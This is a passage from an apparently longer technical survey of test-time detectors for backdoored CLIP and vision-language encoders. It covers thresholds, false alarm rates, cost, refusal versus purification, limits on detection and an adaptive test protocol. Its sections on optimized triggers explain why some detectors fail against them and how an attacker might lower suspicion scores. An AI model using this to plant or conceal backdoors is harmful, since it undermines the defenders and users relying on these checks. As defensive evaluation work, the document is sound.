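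STRIP's score of 0.987 is consistent with the argument about image embeddings, because STRIP uses the final class probabilities, which include everything the meta-net does to the text. The score also shows that a detector can find this backdoor without information about its location. The result is still surprising, because STRIP scored only 0.025 on an ordinary blended trigger with another CLIP vision transformer. The faint noise evidently keeps working when another image covers it, at least in the one model tested.

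BDetCLIP's result is harder to interpret. With its usual texts, the score depends on the image only through the image embedding. In CoCoOp, the learned vectors change with the image, so the adapted texts can change as well. The adapted score may therefore reflect the shift in the text embeddings that *CLIP-Inspector* describes. Running BDetCLIP on the same model with its original, fixed texts would settle this. An AUROC near 0.5 would support *CLIP-Inspector*'s view, and one near 0.98 would show that the image embeddings alone are informative enough for detection.

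Other descriptions of the attack allow for that second outcome. Bai and colleagues intended the trigger to change both image and text features, and *SABRE-FL* (2025) also describes changes in both. Overlap in a two-dimensional plot doesn't rule out a small, consistent shift in the 512-dimensional embedding space. Such a shift must exist if the meta-net's output separates triggered images from clean ones, because the meta-net receives the picture only as an image embedding. The difficulty for a defender is finding the direction of that shift without triggered examples.

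The meta-net's output is therefore a better place for a detector than the image embedding. An operator could record $h(x)$ for a few thousand clean images and flag new images whose vectors lie far from all of them, using the same nearest-neighbor scores as before. BackdoorIDS could also track $h(x)$ as it masks the image. Both ideas are untested, but they follow from the tight cluster that *CLIP-Inspector* found.

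Someone who has the weights may not need a test-time detector. For each class, CLIP-Inspector searches for a faint noise pattern that makes the model assign unrelated images to that class. It identified the target class in nine of ten models attacked with BadCLIP (Bai). Fine-tuning on correctly labeled images with the recovered pattern added then cut the attack's average success rate from 98.48% to 7.61%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

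An even simpler check is to compare the delivered encoders with the published CLIP weights. If they are identical, the operator can discard the meta-net and return to ordinary captions, which reduced the attack to chance level in Xiang and colleagues' test. Discarding the meta-net loses the accuracy gained from tuning, but someone who still has the training images can tune a new one without changing the encoders.

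## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

Every detector needs a threshold for how suspicious an image must look before it is flagged. Operators usually have clean images, which are enough to set the false positive rate fairly accurately but not to measure how many triggered images the detector will catch.

### Using the lowest clean score

BDetCLIP flags images with low scores. Niu and colleagues set the threshold at the lowest score among a small set of clean images. An operator can work out this rule's false alarm rate without knowing how the scores are distributed.

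Suppose the reference set has $n$ clean images and a new clean image arrives. If the images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the $n+1$ images is equally likely, each has the same chance of scoring lowest. BDetCLIP flags the new image only if it scores below all the others. Ignoring ties, the expected false positive rate is therefore

$$\Pr(\text{false alarm})=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

This gives 1% for 99 reference images and 0.1% for 999.

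These are averages over all the reference sets the operator might have drawn, and a particular set can give a higher rate. The false positive rate exceeds $\alpha$ when none of the $n$ images falls in the lowest $\alpha$ share of clean scores, which happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. With 99 images, the rate has a 37% chance of exceeding 1% and a 5% chance of exceeding 3%. To be 95% sure of staying below 1%, the operator needs 299 images, and to be equally sure of staying below 0.1%, 2,995.

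A drawback of the rule is that it ties the false positive rate to the size of the reference set. Adding clean images can only lower the threshold, so with a larger set the detector raises fewer false alarms but also catches fewer triggered images. An operator with 10,000 clean images who can accept false alarms on 1% of clean traffic should use the 100th lowest score instead. In general, the $k$-th lowest of $n$ scores gives an expected rate of $k/(n+1)$. The actual rate has a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points in this example, compared with 1 point for the lowest of 99 scores.

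The lowest-score rule is also fragile if the "clean" images come from recent traffic and one of them has a trigger. The threshold is then no higher than that image's score. By symmetry, a new image with the same trigger has at most an even chance of scoring lower, so the detector misses at least half of such images on average. With $m$ triggered images in the set, it catches at most $1/(m+1)$ of them on average. A few triggered images would hardly change a threshold set at the 100th lowest score.

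Niu and colleagues call their rule relatively simple and say a defender could instead choose a threshold by its false negative rate, which would require triggered images. Their preprint reports AUROCs but not detection rates at the rule's threshold.

### Adding a safety margin

Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, propose a threshold with a guarantee. The operator chooses a maximum false positive rate $\alpha$ and a probability $\delta$ of exceeding it. For a detector that flags high scores, the threshold $\lambda$ satisfies

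$$\hat F(\lambda)=1-\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat F(\lambda)$ is the share of reference images that score no higher than $\lambda$. The square root is a safety margin for the limited size of the reference set.

With 1,000 reference images, which is Xian and colleagues' default, and both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ at 5%, the margin is 0.043. This is large enough to put the threshold above 99.3% of the clean scores, so the typical false positive rate is about 0.7%, although the operator was willing to accept 5%. An exact binomial calculation gives the same guarantee with the 39th highest clean score as the threshold. This lower threshold raises the typical false positive rate to 3.9% and catches more triggered images.

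If the margin is larger than $\alpha$, as it is here for $\alpha=1\%$, Xian and colleagues set the threshold at the highest clean score. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, but the chance that the false positive rate exceeds $\alpha$ is $(1-\alpha)^n$, or about 0.004% with 1,000 images and $\alpha=1\%$.

BackdoorIDS only counts clusters, so it has no score to which an operator could apply such rules. The operator could construct one from the scale factor, though this variant is untested. For each image, the operator would find the smallest factor above 4 at which all the embeddings form one cluster. Any larger factor also gives one cluster, so this number works as a suspicion score, and the operator can set a threshold on it by rank. The embeddings don't depend on the factor, so the image needs encoding only once.

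### When incoming images differ from the reference set

All these calculations assume that incoming clean images come from the same distribution as the reference set. Xian and colleagues took both from the same dataset, and their measured false positive rates agreed with the theory. In a live service, however, the reference set might contain vacation photos while users upload screenshots and product pictures.

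Even a modest difference between the service's images and the reference set can make the threshold unreliable. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags the lowest 1% of the reference set. If the service's images score one standard deviation lower on average, the false positive rate rises to 9%. If they score one standard deviation higher, it falls to 0.04%, but triggered versions of those images may also score higher and go undetected.

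Huang and colleagues' tests of DetectViT, which compares attention heads, show how much the choice of reference images matters. DetectViT computes two scores and sets the threshold for each at its mean plus three standard deviations over 64 or 128 clean images. If the scores are normally distributed, 0.13% of clean images exceed one such threshold, so the two together should flag at most 0.27%. The table gives results with 128 reference images from five of the seven datasets they tried. The CLIP encoder was backdoored with BadCLIP (Liang) and processed ImageNet photos, while LLaVA-1.5 was backdoored with BadVision and captioned COCO photos.

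| Reference images | CLIP: clean images flagged | LLaVA-1.5: clean images flagged | LLaVA-1.5: triggered images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.17% | 3.00% | 96% |
| PASCAL VOC (everyday objects) | 2.65% | 0.16% | 91% |
| Flowers102 | 5.63% | 5.84% | 97% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 6.34% | 0.32% | 92% |
| Food101 | 8.52% | 2.95% | 96% |

On CLIP, DetectViT caught every triggered image with every reference set, but its false positive rate varied by a factor of 50 across the sets. The thresholds were off because scores for food photos have a different mean and spread than scores for ImageNet photos. The shape of the score distribution is unlikely to explain the variation. Huang and colleagues found that 99.61% of clean ImageNet photos had main scores within three standard deviations of the mean, close to the 99.73% expected from a normal distribution.

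Replacing the three-standard-deviation rule with a percentile doesn't solve this. With iNaturalist and the 99th percentile, the false positive rate was 0.52% on CLIP and 6.32% on LLaVA-1.5, both higher than before. It is also hard to predict which reference images will work. iNaturalist was the best choice for CLIP but gave LLaVA-1.5 almost 20 times as many false alarms as PASCAL VOC did.

An operator can check the threshold by running the detector on a few thousand recent images. If triggered images are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so the share of images flagged is a good estimate of the false positive rate. If the detector flags 8% of images when the operator expected 0.2%, either the reference set is unsuitable or an attack is under way. Inspecting a sample of the flagged images should help distinguish the two, at least for visible triggers.

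The threshold matters much less when a detector widely separates the scores of clean and triggered images. *CleanSight*, the method in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), kept a true positive rate near 100% as the threshold rose and false alarms fell. With such a detector, a cautious operator can set a high threshold. But the separation is known only for tested attacks, and a new trigger may produce scores much closer to those of clean images.

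### What a high AUROC leaves open

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those that would flag half of the clean images. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of clean images needs to know the true positive rate at that threshold. Estimating that rate from the AUROC requires assumptions about how the detector's scores are distributed for clean and triggered images.

The simplest assumption is that clean and triggered scores both follow normal distributions with the same variance. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the true positive rate at a false positive rate $f$ is then

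$$\mathrm{TPR}(f)=\Phi\big(\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})-\Phi^{-1}(1-f)\big)$$

BDetCLIP's average AUROC for the ant target was 0.964. If the scores of clean and triggered images are normally distributed with equal variance, BDetCLIP would catch 59% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 1%, and 29% at 0.1%.

Equal variance may be too generous here. Triggered images have similar embeddings, and the rough calculation for BDetCLIP suggested that their scores vary about half as much as those of clean images. The same AUROC of 0.964 then corresponds to very different detection rates:

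| Spread of triggered scores | Caught at 5% false positives | Caught at 1% | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half that of clean scores | 77% | 26% | 2% |
| Equal | 82% | 59% | 29% |
| Twice that of clean scores | 88% | 80% | 68% |

With the narrower spread, most triggered images score just inside the range of clean images. A threshold set for a 5% false positive rate catches most of them, but one set for 0.1% catches almost none. Without any assumption about the score distributions, an AUROC of 0.964 doesn't guarantee that the detector catches any triggered images at a 1% false positive rate, because that guarantee requires an AUROC above 0.99.

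The AUROC of 0.964 is also an average over four attacks, with individual values from 0.942 to 0.990. Under the equal-variance assumption, the detector would catch between 46% and 83% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 1%, depending on the attack. Reporting each attack's true positive rate at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1% would add one line to a table and make these assumptions unnecessary.

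Measuring such low rates requires many clean images. At a true rate of 0.1%, a test on 1,000 clean images produces one false alarm on average, and 37% of such tests produce none. DetectViT's 0.17% rate is well supported because it comes from about 80 false alarms among 47,500 clean photos.

### How many flags are real

Even when both rates are known, the meaning of a flag depends on how common triggered images are. If a share $\pi$ of the traffic is triggered, the share of flagged images that are triggered is

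$$\frac{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}}$$

BackdoorIDS makes a useful example because Huang and colleagues published both rates for CLIP with a vision transformer, 95.84% for triggered images and 25.76% for clean ones. For a million images, this gives:

| Share of traffic triggered | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Share of flags that are real |
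|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 287,520 | 180,320 | 61% |
| 5% | 47,920 | 244,720 | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96 | 257,574 | 0.04% |

The top row uses the share of triggered images in Niu and colleagues' main tests, and the middle row uses the share in Huang and colleagues' tests. Such high shares are reasonable in an experiment, because measuring a true positive rate takes many triggered images, and neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate depends on the mix. But a test set with 30% triggered images makes BackdoorIDS's flags look far more reliable than they would be if triggered images were rare. If one image in 10,000 is triggered, only about one flag in 2,700 is correct.

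In the later DetectViT tests, Huang and colleagues measured BackdoorIDS again on the same attack. It detected 93.24% of triggered images, with a false positive rate of 16.88%. If one image in 10,000 is triggered, this raises the share of flags that are real to only 0.06%. BackdoorIDS's coarser grid, with rates of 86.4% and 6.67%, raises it to 0.13%. DetectViT's best result on CLIP, 100% and 0.17%, gives 5.6%, so about 17 of every 18 flags would still be false alarms. For half of the flags to be real, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the share of triggered images.

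Running a second detector on the flagged images reduces false alarms. Suppose BDetCLIP flags 1% of clean images, BackdoorIDS flags 25.76%, and the two err independently. Then both flag only 0.26% of clean images. However, the pair catches a triggered image only if both detectors flag it, so it misses every image that either one misses. Independence is also doubtful, since an unusual photo may cause false alarms in several detectors at once.

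Counting flags by predicted class may reveal an attack even when no single flag is convincing. If a million images are spread evenly over 1,000 classes, BackdoorIDS produces about 258 false alarms per class, with a standard deviation of around 16. Triggered images nearly all get the same label, so 96 of them would raise one class's count to about 354, six standard deviations above normal. Real traffic is never spread so evenly, so the operator would have to compare each class with its own earlier counts. A sudden rise in flagged "bananas" also suggests that banana is the target class.

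### Running time

Niu and colleagues timed four detectors on 50,000 ImageNet photos. Huang and colleagues timed six on a CLIP vision transformer, using 100 images and one RTX 4090 graphics card.

| Detector | Time for 50,000 images | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| BDetCLIP | 3 min | |
| SCALE-UP | 9 min | 0.070 |
| STRIP | 254 min | |
| TeCo | 638 min | 1.845 |
| DetectViT | | 0.016 |
| DeDe | | 0.103 |
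| BackdoorIDS | | 0.256 |
| PatchProcessing | | 0.826 |

The two columns come from different setups, so they should not be combined. SCALE-UP's 9 minutes works out to 0.011 seconds per image, about a sixth of the time in the other column. Large batches could explain the difference.

The times in each column vary mainly with how many altered copies a detector makes and how long each copy takes to produce. SCALE-UP makes five copies and STRIP makes 64. TeCo makes about as many as STRIP but has to compute blur, frost and other slow effects. DetectViT spends most of its time encoding the image, which the service has to do anyway. DeDe's time excludes training its decoder.

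To check a million images a day, BackdoorIDS would need about 71 hours of computing, or three graphics cards running constantly, and TeCo would need 22 cards. At the speed in the first column, BDetCLIP would finish in about an hour. A slow detector is therefore easier to justify as a second test than as the first. If BDetCLIP clears 99% of the images, BackdoorIDS can check the rest in about 43 minutes.

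### Refusing, cleaning or reviewing a flagged image

The simplest response to a flagged image is to refuse it. An alternative is purification, which alters the image to disable any trigger before it is classified as usual. ZIP degrades an image with a linear transformation and restores it with an image-generating model. SampDetox works in much the same way but degrades the image with noise. Neither needs a detector, because both can process every image.

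Huang and colleagues compared these approaches on CLIP with a vision transformer, using an optimized patch trigger. They counted every refused clean image as a classification error.

| Defense | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 61.39% |
| ZIP, all images | 54.68% | 47.54% |
| SampDetox, all images | 46.57% | 49.34% |
| DeDe, refusing flagged images | 44.84% | 44.46% |
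| PatchProcessing, refusing flagged images | 16.44% | 45.69% |
| BackdoorIDS, refusing flagged images | 4.12% | 46.92% |

Refusal with BackdoorIDS lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points and stopped nearly all attacks, while purification with SampDetox lowered accuracy by 12 points and let almost half of the attacks through. Purification is therefore a poor choice here, since it preserves only slightly more accuracy on clean images. On the small encoder attacked by BadEncoder, refusal was better on both measures, with 4.53% attack success and 65.69% accuracy, compared with 11.38% and 63.52% for SampDetox.

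Another option is to clean only the flagged images with SampDetox. A rough estimate from the table puts overall accuracy at about 58%, close to the original 61%. Without a defense, CLIP would have classified about 56% of the wrongly flagged images correctly, and the estimate assumes that SampDetox preserves the same proportion of these correct answers as it does on clean images in general. Attack success would be about 49%, because the detector flags 95.84% of triggered images but SampDetox fails on nearly half of them. This combination suits a service that wants to avoid refusing customers' pictures and can tolerate some successful attacks.

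*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) defends against adversarial images, which carry small perturbations that mislead a model without a backdoor. It sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of clean ImageNet scores, keeps that threshold for all other datasets, and tries to correct the images it flags. A false positive rate of 5% is easier to accept when a false alarm leads to an attempted correction instead of a refusal.

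If one image in 10,000 is triggered, BackdoorIDS refuses about 2,700 clean images for every triggered one. This is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more harm than wrongly refusing 2,700 clean images. That could be true of a filter for illegal pictures, but it is very unlikely to be true of a photo library's search function.

Human review avoids refusing clean images. Reviewers don't have to find the trigger, which may be too faint to see. They only have to check whether the label fits the picture, because correcting a dog photo labeled "banana" undoes the attack. But at five seconds per image, reviewing the 257,670 flags in the example would take 358 hours. DetectViT with the iNaturalist threshold would produce about 1,800 flags, which would take two and a half hours to review, but with the Food101 threshold, reviewing its flags would take 118 hours.

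## Testing a detector against triggers optimized to look natural

The share of triggered images that a detector catches depends on the trigger. Most of the triggers discussed so far, such as checkerboards and white squares, are unrelated to the target class. An attacker can instead optimize the trigger so that triggered images have embeddings close to those of real images and captions of that class. These images look natural only in their embeddings. A person looking at a triggered photo of a dog would still see a dog, perhaps with an odd patch in the middle.

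### How an optimized trigger differs from an arbitrary patch

A clean encoder treats a dog photo with a checkerboard in the corner as a dog photo. Poisoning has to teach it to link checkerboards with bananas. Huang, Erfani and colleagues found that the triggered images usually end up in a sparse region of their own. An optimized trigger already moves a photo some way toward real banana photos in a clean encoder, so poisoning has to change the encoder less.

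Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe such an attack on CLIP in *BadCLIP* and argue that this approach has two advantages for the attacker. The encoder's weights need to change less, which makes the backdoor harder to find by inspecting the model. Fine-tuning on clean data is also less likely to remove the backdoor, because the poisoned images resemble real images of the target class. After fine-tuning defenses, their attack succeeded about 45 percentage points more often than earlier ones. They designed it to survive model inspection and fine-tuning, not to evade test-time detectors. Testing a detector on BadCLIP (Liang) therefore does not test it against an attacker who is trying to evade it.

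There is also a theoretical reason to expect detection to be harder when attackers choose their own triggers. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) defines a game in which an attacker starts with a function and receives a random input as the trigger. The attacker picks a second function that differs from the original on the trigger but almost nowhere else. The defender then gets either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to work out which. The trigger is random because an attacker who could choose it, as someone attacking a real encoder can, would find it too easy to plant an undetectable backdoor.

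### Which signals should weaken

STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo test how the predicted label changes when the image is altered. A trigger that resembles bananas to the encoder can still control the label after another photo is overlaid, so STRIP should work about as well as it does on an ordinary patch. TeCo is more vulnerable because it flags images that withstand some corruptions much better than others. If the encoder treats the trigger like a real object, noise, blur and fog should affect it much as they affect other objects. SCALE-UP's result is harder to predict because it depends on how the trigger's colors change when pixel values are amplified.

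BDetCLIP should perform considerably worse on these triggers. Its score is a fixed function of the embedding, so a triggered image with the same embedding as a banana photo gets the same score. The resulting AUROC depends on the target class. Suppose triggered images imitate their target perfectly and there are three equally common classes whose scores don't overlap. Bananas have the most suspicious scores, followed by dogs and then cars. The AUROC is then 0.83 if the target is "banana", 0.5 if it is "dog" and 0.17 if it is "car".

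The average of these three values is 0.5, and this holds for any number of equally common classes. Triggered images with random targets then have the same distribution of embeddings as clean images, so no score computed from the embedding can beat chance on average over all targets. But with a single target, a detector can have a high AUROC just because it scores all banana photos as suspicious.

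Subspace Detection should weaken for a similar reason. It flags images that lie close to the predicted caption but far from other wordings of it. A real banana photo matches many sentences about bananas, and a triggered image with a similar embedding will match them too. If the trigger only makes the image match the text of one caption, the test could still work.

Triggers optimized to look natural weaken the nearest-neighbor scores most directly, because the triggered images are no longer isolated. Suppose the reference set has 10,000 images, ten of them bananas, and the detector uses the 16 nearest neighbors. A real banana photo and a triggered image right next to it in embedding space have nearly the same neighbors, so SLOF and DAO give them nearly the same score. Removing the ten bananas from the reference set doesn't help, because real banana photos would then look isolated too.

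Masking should work better against these triggers because BackdoorIDS detects an abrupt move in the embedding once the mask covers the trigger, however ordinary the embedding was before. For example, covering the patch on a dog photo moves the embedding from the bananas to the dogs. Among optimized triggers that cover the whole picture, BackdoorIDS caught 97% of images with BadVision's trigger on LLaVA-1.5 but only 45% with another trigger on CLIP.

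DeDe falls somewhere in between. Triggered embeddings now resemble something the decoder saw in training, but they still don't match the pieces of the photo that the decoder receives with them.

### AUROCs on BadCLIP (Liang)

Niu and colleagues ran four detectors on BadCLIP (Liang) with "banana" as the target. The table also gives their results for an ordinary patch with the same target:

| Detector | Ordinary patch | BadCLIP (Liang) | BadCLIP (Liang) after CleanCLIP |
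|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.772 | 0.794 | 0.732 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.510 |
| TeCo | 0.827 | 0.443 | 0.433 |
| BDetCLIP | 0.930 | 0.694 | 0.909 |

The first two columns fit the expectations fairly well. STRIP hardly changes, TeCo drops to slightly below chance, and BDetCLIP falls from clearly the best of the four to second, behind STRIP. STRIP still isn't a good choice, because its score reverses on many blended triggers.

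Neither detector would be much use at a low false positive rate. If clean and triggered scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, BDetCLIP's AUROC of 0.694 means catching about 5% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 1%, and STRIP's 0.794 means catching about 12%. BDetCLIP's figure may be too high, because with only one target class we can't tell how much of the 0.694 comes from the trigger and how much from the scores that bananas get anyway.

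The last column gives results after fine-tuning the backdoored model on clean image-caption pairs with CleanCLIP, Bansal and colleagues' method. The attack still succeeded 90.2% of the time, so fine-tuning alone was a poor defense. But it raised BDetCLIP's AUROC to 0.909, while the other three detectors got worse. Niu and colleagues considered CleanCLIP combined with BDetCLIP the most powerful defense against BadCLIP (Liang) at the time.

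Under the same normal model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.909 would catch about a third of triggered images at a false positive rate of 1%. About 60% of all triggered images would then pass the detector and be classified as the target class. The combination also requires fine-tuning, which many users of a test-time detector can't do.

Niu and colleagues don't explain the improvement. Fine-tuning on clean pairs may move ordinary photos closer to descriptive text and leave triggered images where they were, since none occur in the fine-tuning data. Comparing each group's average BDetCLIP score before and after fine-tuning would test this explanation. If it is right, the gain should carry over to other targets, but the gain might not carry over if it comes from a change in the scores of banana photos.

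### Detection rates on BadCLIP (Liang)

Huang and colleagues used the same target class and ImageNet photos, with the trigger on 5% of them. They measured true and false positive rates at one setting of each detector:

| Image encoder | Detector | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | PatchProcessing | 63.11% | 31.84% | 31.3 |
| ResNet-50 | DeDe | 70.20% | 25.26% | 44.9 |
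| ResNet-50 | BackdoorIDS | 93.08% | 28.38% | 64.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | PatchProcessing | 82.97% | 26.78% | 56.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | DeDe | 55.12% | 27.97% | 27.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | BackdoorIDS | 95.84% | 25.76% | 70.1 |

BackdoorIDS caught far more triggered images than the other two, as the reasoning about masking would suggest. It also flagged more than a quarter of clean photos, which is too many for most services. On the vision transformer, the true positive rate stayed between 95.0% and 96.5% over ten random masking orders, and the false positive rate stayed between 25.6% and 25.9%.

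The few triggered images that BackdoorIDS missed were nearly all working attacks. On ResNet-50, it missed 6.92% of triggered images, and the same percentage were still classified as the target class. On ViT-B/32, it missed 4.16%, and 4.12% were still classified as the target class. With the Drupe attack, by contrast, the trigger had failed in about half of the missed images.

The baselines' ResNet-50 figures fail the same check. DeDe missed 29.80% of triggered images, yet Huang and colleagues report that the attack succeeded on 36.68% after the flagged images were refused. For PatchProcessing, the figures are 36.89% and 38.22%. An attack can't succeed on more images than the detector lets through, so at least one figure in each pair must be wrong or calculated differently. The ViT-B/32 figures don't have this problem.

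DeDe did better on this attack in Hou and colleagues' own tests, with AUROCs between 0.798 and 0.936.

DetectViT had the most encouraging result, catching every triggered image on a CLIP vision transformer, although its false positive rate depended heavily on the reference images. An optimized trigger can evidently leave clear traces in the attention heads even when it gives the image an ordinary-looking embedding.

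Song and colleagues report that Subspace Detection averaged an AUROC of 0.922 on ImageNet across seven attacks, including one called BadCLIP. This is presumably Liang and colleagues' attack, since the tests used poisoned image-caption pairs and ordinary zero-shot classification. On the same attacks, STRIP averaged 0.456, SCALE-UP 0.577, and a test with a single paraphrase 0.686.

The average is weak evidence of how well Subspace Detection works on BadCLIP. The method's AUROC was 0.962, 0.994 and 0.931 on three of the other attacks. If it was 1.0 on the remaining three, it would be only about 0.57 on BadCLIP. The actual BadCLIP figure may well be much higher, but an operator worried about optimized triggers needs to see it separately.

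BadCLIP++ (February 2026) reports near-chance detection curves for STRIP, SCALE-UP, TeCo, BDetCLIP and DeDe on its own optimized triggers. However, BDetCLIP is far from chance on another of the paper's metrics. The paper did not test Subspace Detection or BackdoorIDS.

### Why the studies can't be ranked against each other

It is tempting to conclude that BackdoorIDS beats BDetCLIP on BadCLIP (Liang), but the published numbers don't establish this. Niu and colleagues report AUROCs, while Huang and colleagues report a single pair of rates. Knowing one point on a detector's curve, with true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$, only limits the AUROC to a range. The curve can't fall as the false positive rate rises, so

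$$t(1-f)\ \le\ \mathrm{AUROC}\ \le\ 1-f(1-t)$$

For BackdoorIDS on ResNet-50, this gives a range of 0.67 to 0.98, which includes both BDetCLIP's 0.694 and STRIP's 0.794. A more usual curve, rising steeply at first and then flattening steadily, would put BackdoorIDS at 0.82 or above. Huang and colleagues could settle this by publishing the rates for many scale factors.

Even if the tests used the same metric, they would involve different backdoored models because each team ran the attack itself. Results can differ considerably between setups. DeDe's true positive rate was 85.0% in Hou and colleagues' test but 55.1% or 70.2% in Huang and colleagues' tests, depending on the encoder. BackdoorIDS had false positive rates on CLIP of 25.76% and 16.88% in two tests by its own developers.

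Comparisons within one study are safer because all the detectors face the same encoder and images, but someone still has to choose each detector's settings. BDetCLIP uses texts that GPT-4 wrote to its developers' instructions, and DeDe needs auxiliary images that may not suit the encoder. A baseline with default settings can look worse than it would if it were tuned as carefully as the study's own method.

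### How much any detector can achieve

If optimized triggers keep improving, detection must become impossible at some point. To find that point, consider only images that the encoder assigns to the target class. Let $z$ be everything the detector uses to compute its score, such as the image embedding. Let $P$ be the distribution of $z$ over triggered images and $Q$ its distribution over real images of the class.

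Any detector with a fixed threshold flags an image when $z$ falls in some set $A$. Its true positive rate on these images is $P(A)$ and its false positive rate is $Q(A)$, so

$$\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}=P(A)-Q(A)\ \le\ \max_{B}\,\big[P(B)-Q(B)\big]=\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The quantity on the right is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For a finite number of possible observations, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Here is an invented example with three:

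| Observation | Triggered images | Real images of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Low score | 50% | 10% |
| Middle score | 30% | 30% |
| High score | 20% | 60% |

The distance is $\tfrac12(0.4+0+0.4)=0.4$. A detector that flags every low score has a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 10%. The difference between these rates equals the distance, which is the largest difference any rule can achieve with these observations.

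At a low false positive rate, detectors may do much worse than the limit suggests. With a false positive rate of 1%, a distance of 0.4 would allow a true positive rate of up to 41%. But in this example, the operator can do no better than flag a random tenth of the low-scoring images, which catches 5% of triggered images. Catching many more would require observations that are common among triggered images and very rare among real ones.

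The limit also constrains the AUROC on the target class. If the true positive rate never exceeds the false positive rate by more than $d$, the AUROC is at most $1-(1-d)^2/2$. For a distance of $d = 0.1$, the AUROC is at most 0.595, and the detector catches at most 11% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 1%.

Restricting the comparison to the target class matters because a detector can do very well in an ordinary test without being able to tell triggered images from clean ones in that class. A detector that flags every image the encoder labels "banana" catches all working attacks with that target. Its false positive rate on ImageNet is only about 0.1%, because about one clean photo in 1,000 gets that label. Within the class, however, its detection and false positive rates are both 100%, so the difference is zero. An operator who somehow knew the target could still use this rule,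 though it would mean refusing every banana, but a test that uses one known target greatly overstates its usefulness.

If triggered and real embeddings had identical distributions, every score computed from the same $z$ would fail on the target class. This includes BDetCLIP, Subspace Detection, the nearest-neighbor scores, any combination of them, and a trained classifier.

BadCLIP (Liang) has not reached that point on every quantity a defender can compute. Any measured difference between the two rates estimates a lower bound on the distance. BackdoorIDS had a difference of 70 points on ViT-B/32. If its false positive rate on real bananas is close to its rate on clean photos in general, the distance for its masked copies is at least about 0.7. A poor result doesn't show that the distance is small, since a better detector might extract more from the same observations.

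### What further observations can add

Giving a detector more observations can't reduce the total variation distance, because the detector can ignore them. Whether they increase it depends on what they reveal about the image. A triggered dog photo still shows a dog, so even when the embedding contains no evidence against the label "banana", the pixels contain plenty, though a defender still needs a way to extract it.

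Suppose a trigger makes the encoder label a photo of a dog as a banana. Once a mask disables the trigger, the same encoder responds to whatever part of the dog is still visible. A real banana photo may also change its label when the mask covers the fruit, but the rest of the picture is less likely to match a completely different class. BackdoorIDS only checks whether the sequence of embeddings splits into separate groups. A detector could also check which class the later embeddings match, though nobody appears to have tested this on optimized triggers.

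A second model can separate triggered images from real ones better, because its response to the picture doesn't depend on the backdoor. Suppose a trusted model labels 85% of real banana photos correctly but labels only 5% of triggered images "banana". Flagging every disagreement between the two models then catches 95% of the triggered images and 15% of the real bananas. The difference between these rates means the distance for the two models together is at least 0.8, even if the suspect encoder's embeddings are useless.

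The second model should be somewhat independent of the trigger as well as the backdoor. An optimized trigger moves photos toward the target even in a clean encoder, so a similar CLIP model might give some triggered images the same label as the suspect encoder does. If it labeled 60% of them "banana", flagging disagreements would catch only the other 40%, and the difference would shrink from 80 points to 25. A model with a different architecture and different training data is therefore a better choice than another copy of CLIP. The operator can use test triggers to measure how often the two models agree.

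An attacker who knows about the masking or the second model can adapt to them too. Each additional requirement may make the attack harder, but measuring how much harder requires a test.

### A test protocol

An adaptive test gives the attacker full knowledge of the detector. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows how much this can change the result, although its detector examines a model's weights rather than images. The detector ranked the exact trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It still did so when attackers froze the layers it examines, even when they disguised the freeze. But an attacker who added the detector's own statistic to the training objective defeated it with no tradeoff, a weakness the earlier tests had not revealed.

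For images, a test could go as follows:

1. **Prepare the encoders.** Plant backdoors in copies of a clean encoder and keep these copies off the live service. Use at least five unrelated target classes and six kinds of trigger: patch, blended, warped, sample-specific, optimized patch and optimized whole-image. This makes 30 encoders. If that is too many, three targets are still much better than one. Include a clean encoder, because every flag on it is a false alarm.

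2. **Fix the settings first.** Choose the prompts, scale factor and other settings without using any triggered images. Set thresholds for false positive rates of 1% and 0.1% on clean images that resemble the service's traffic, and measure the actual rates on a separate set. With 50,000 clean images, a rate of 0.1% produces about 50 false alarms, give or take seven. Write down what result would count as a failure before looking at the outcome.

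3. **Check that each trigger works.** Use photos from outside the target class, and apply the same resizing and compression as the service does. Report the true positive rate for images that the encoder actually assigns to the target. For BackdoorIDS on Drupe, this raises the rate from 83% to about 91%.

4. **Test real images of the target class.** Measure the false positive rate on them separately, to see whether the detector recognizes the trigger or merely flags the class. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photos per class, which isn't enough. Even if none of the 50 causes a false alarm, the true rate could be almost 6%. It takes about 300 photos without a false alarm to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%.

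5. **Let an attacker adapt.** Give a separate team the detector's code, prompts and thresholds, and let it revise the backdoor to lower the suspicion score. Only random choices made for each image, such as the masking order, should stay secret. Test one attacker who can only poison data and another who controls the training. Allow several attempts, and report how many there were, because a single failed attempt is weak evidence that evasion is hard.

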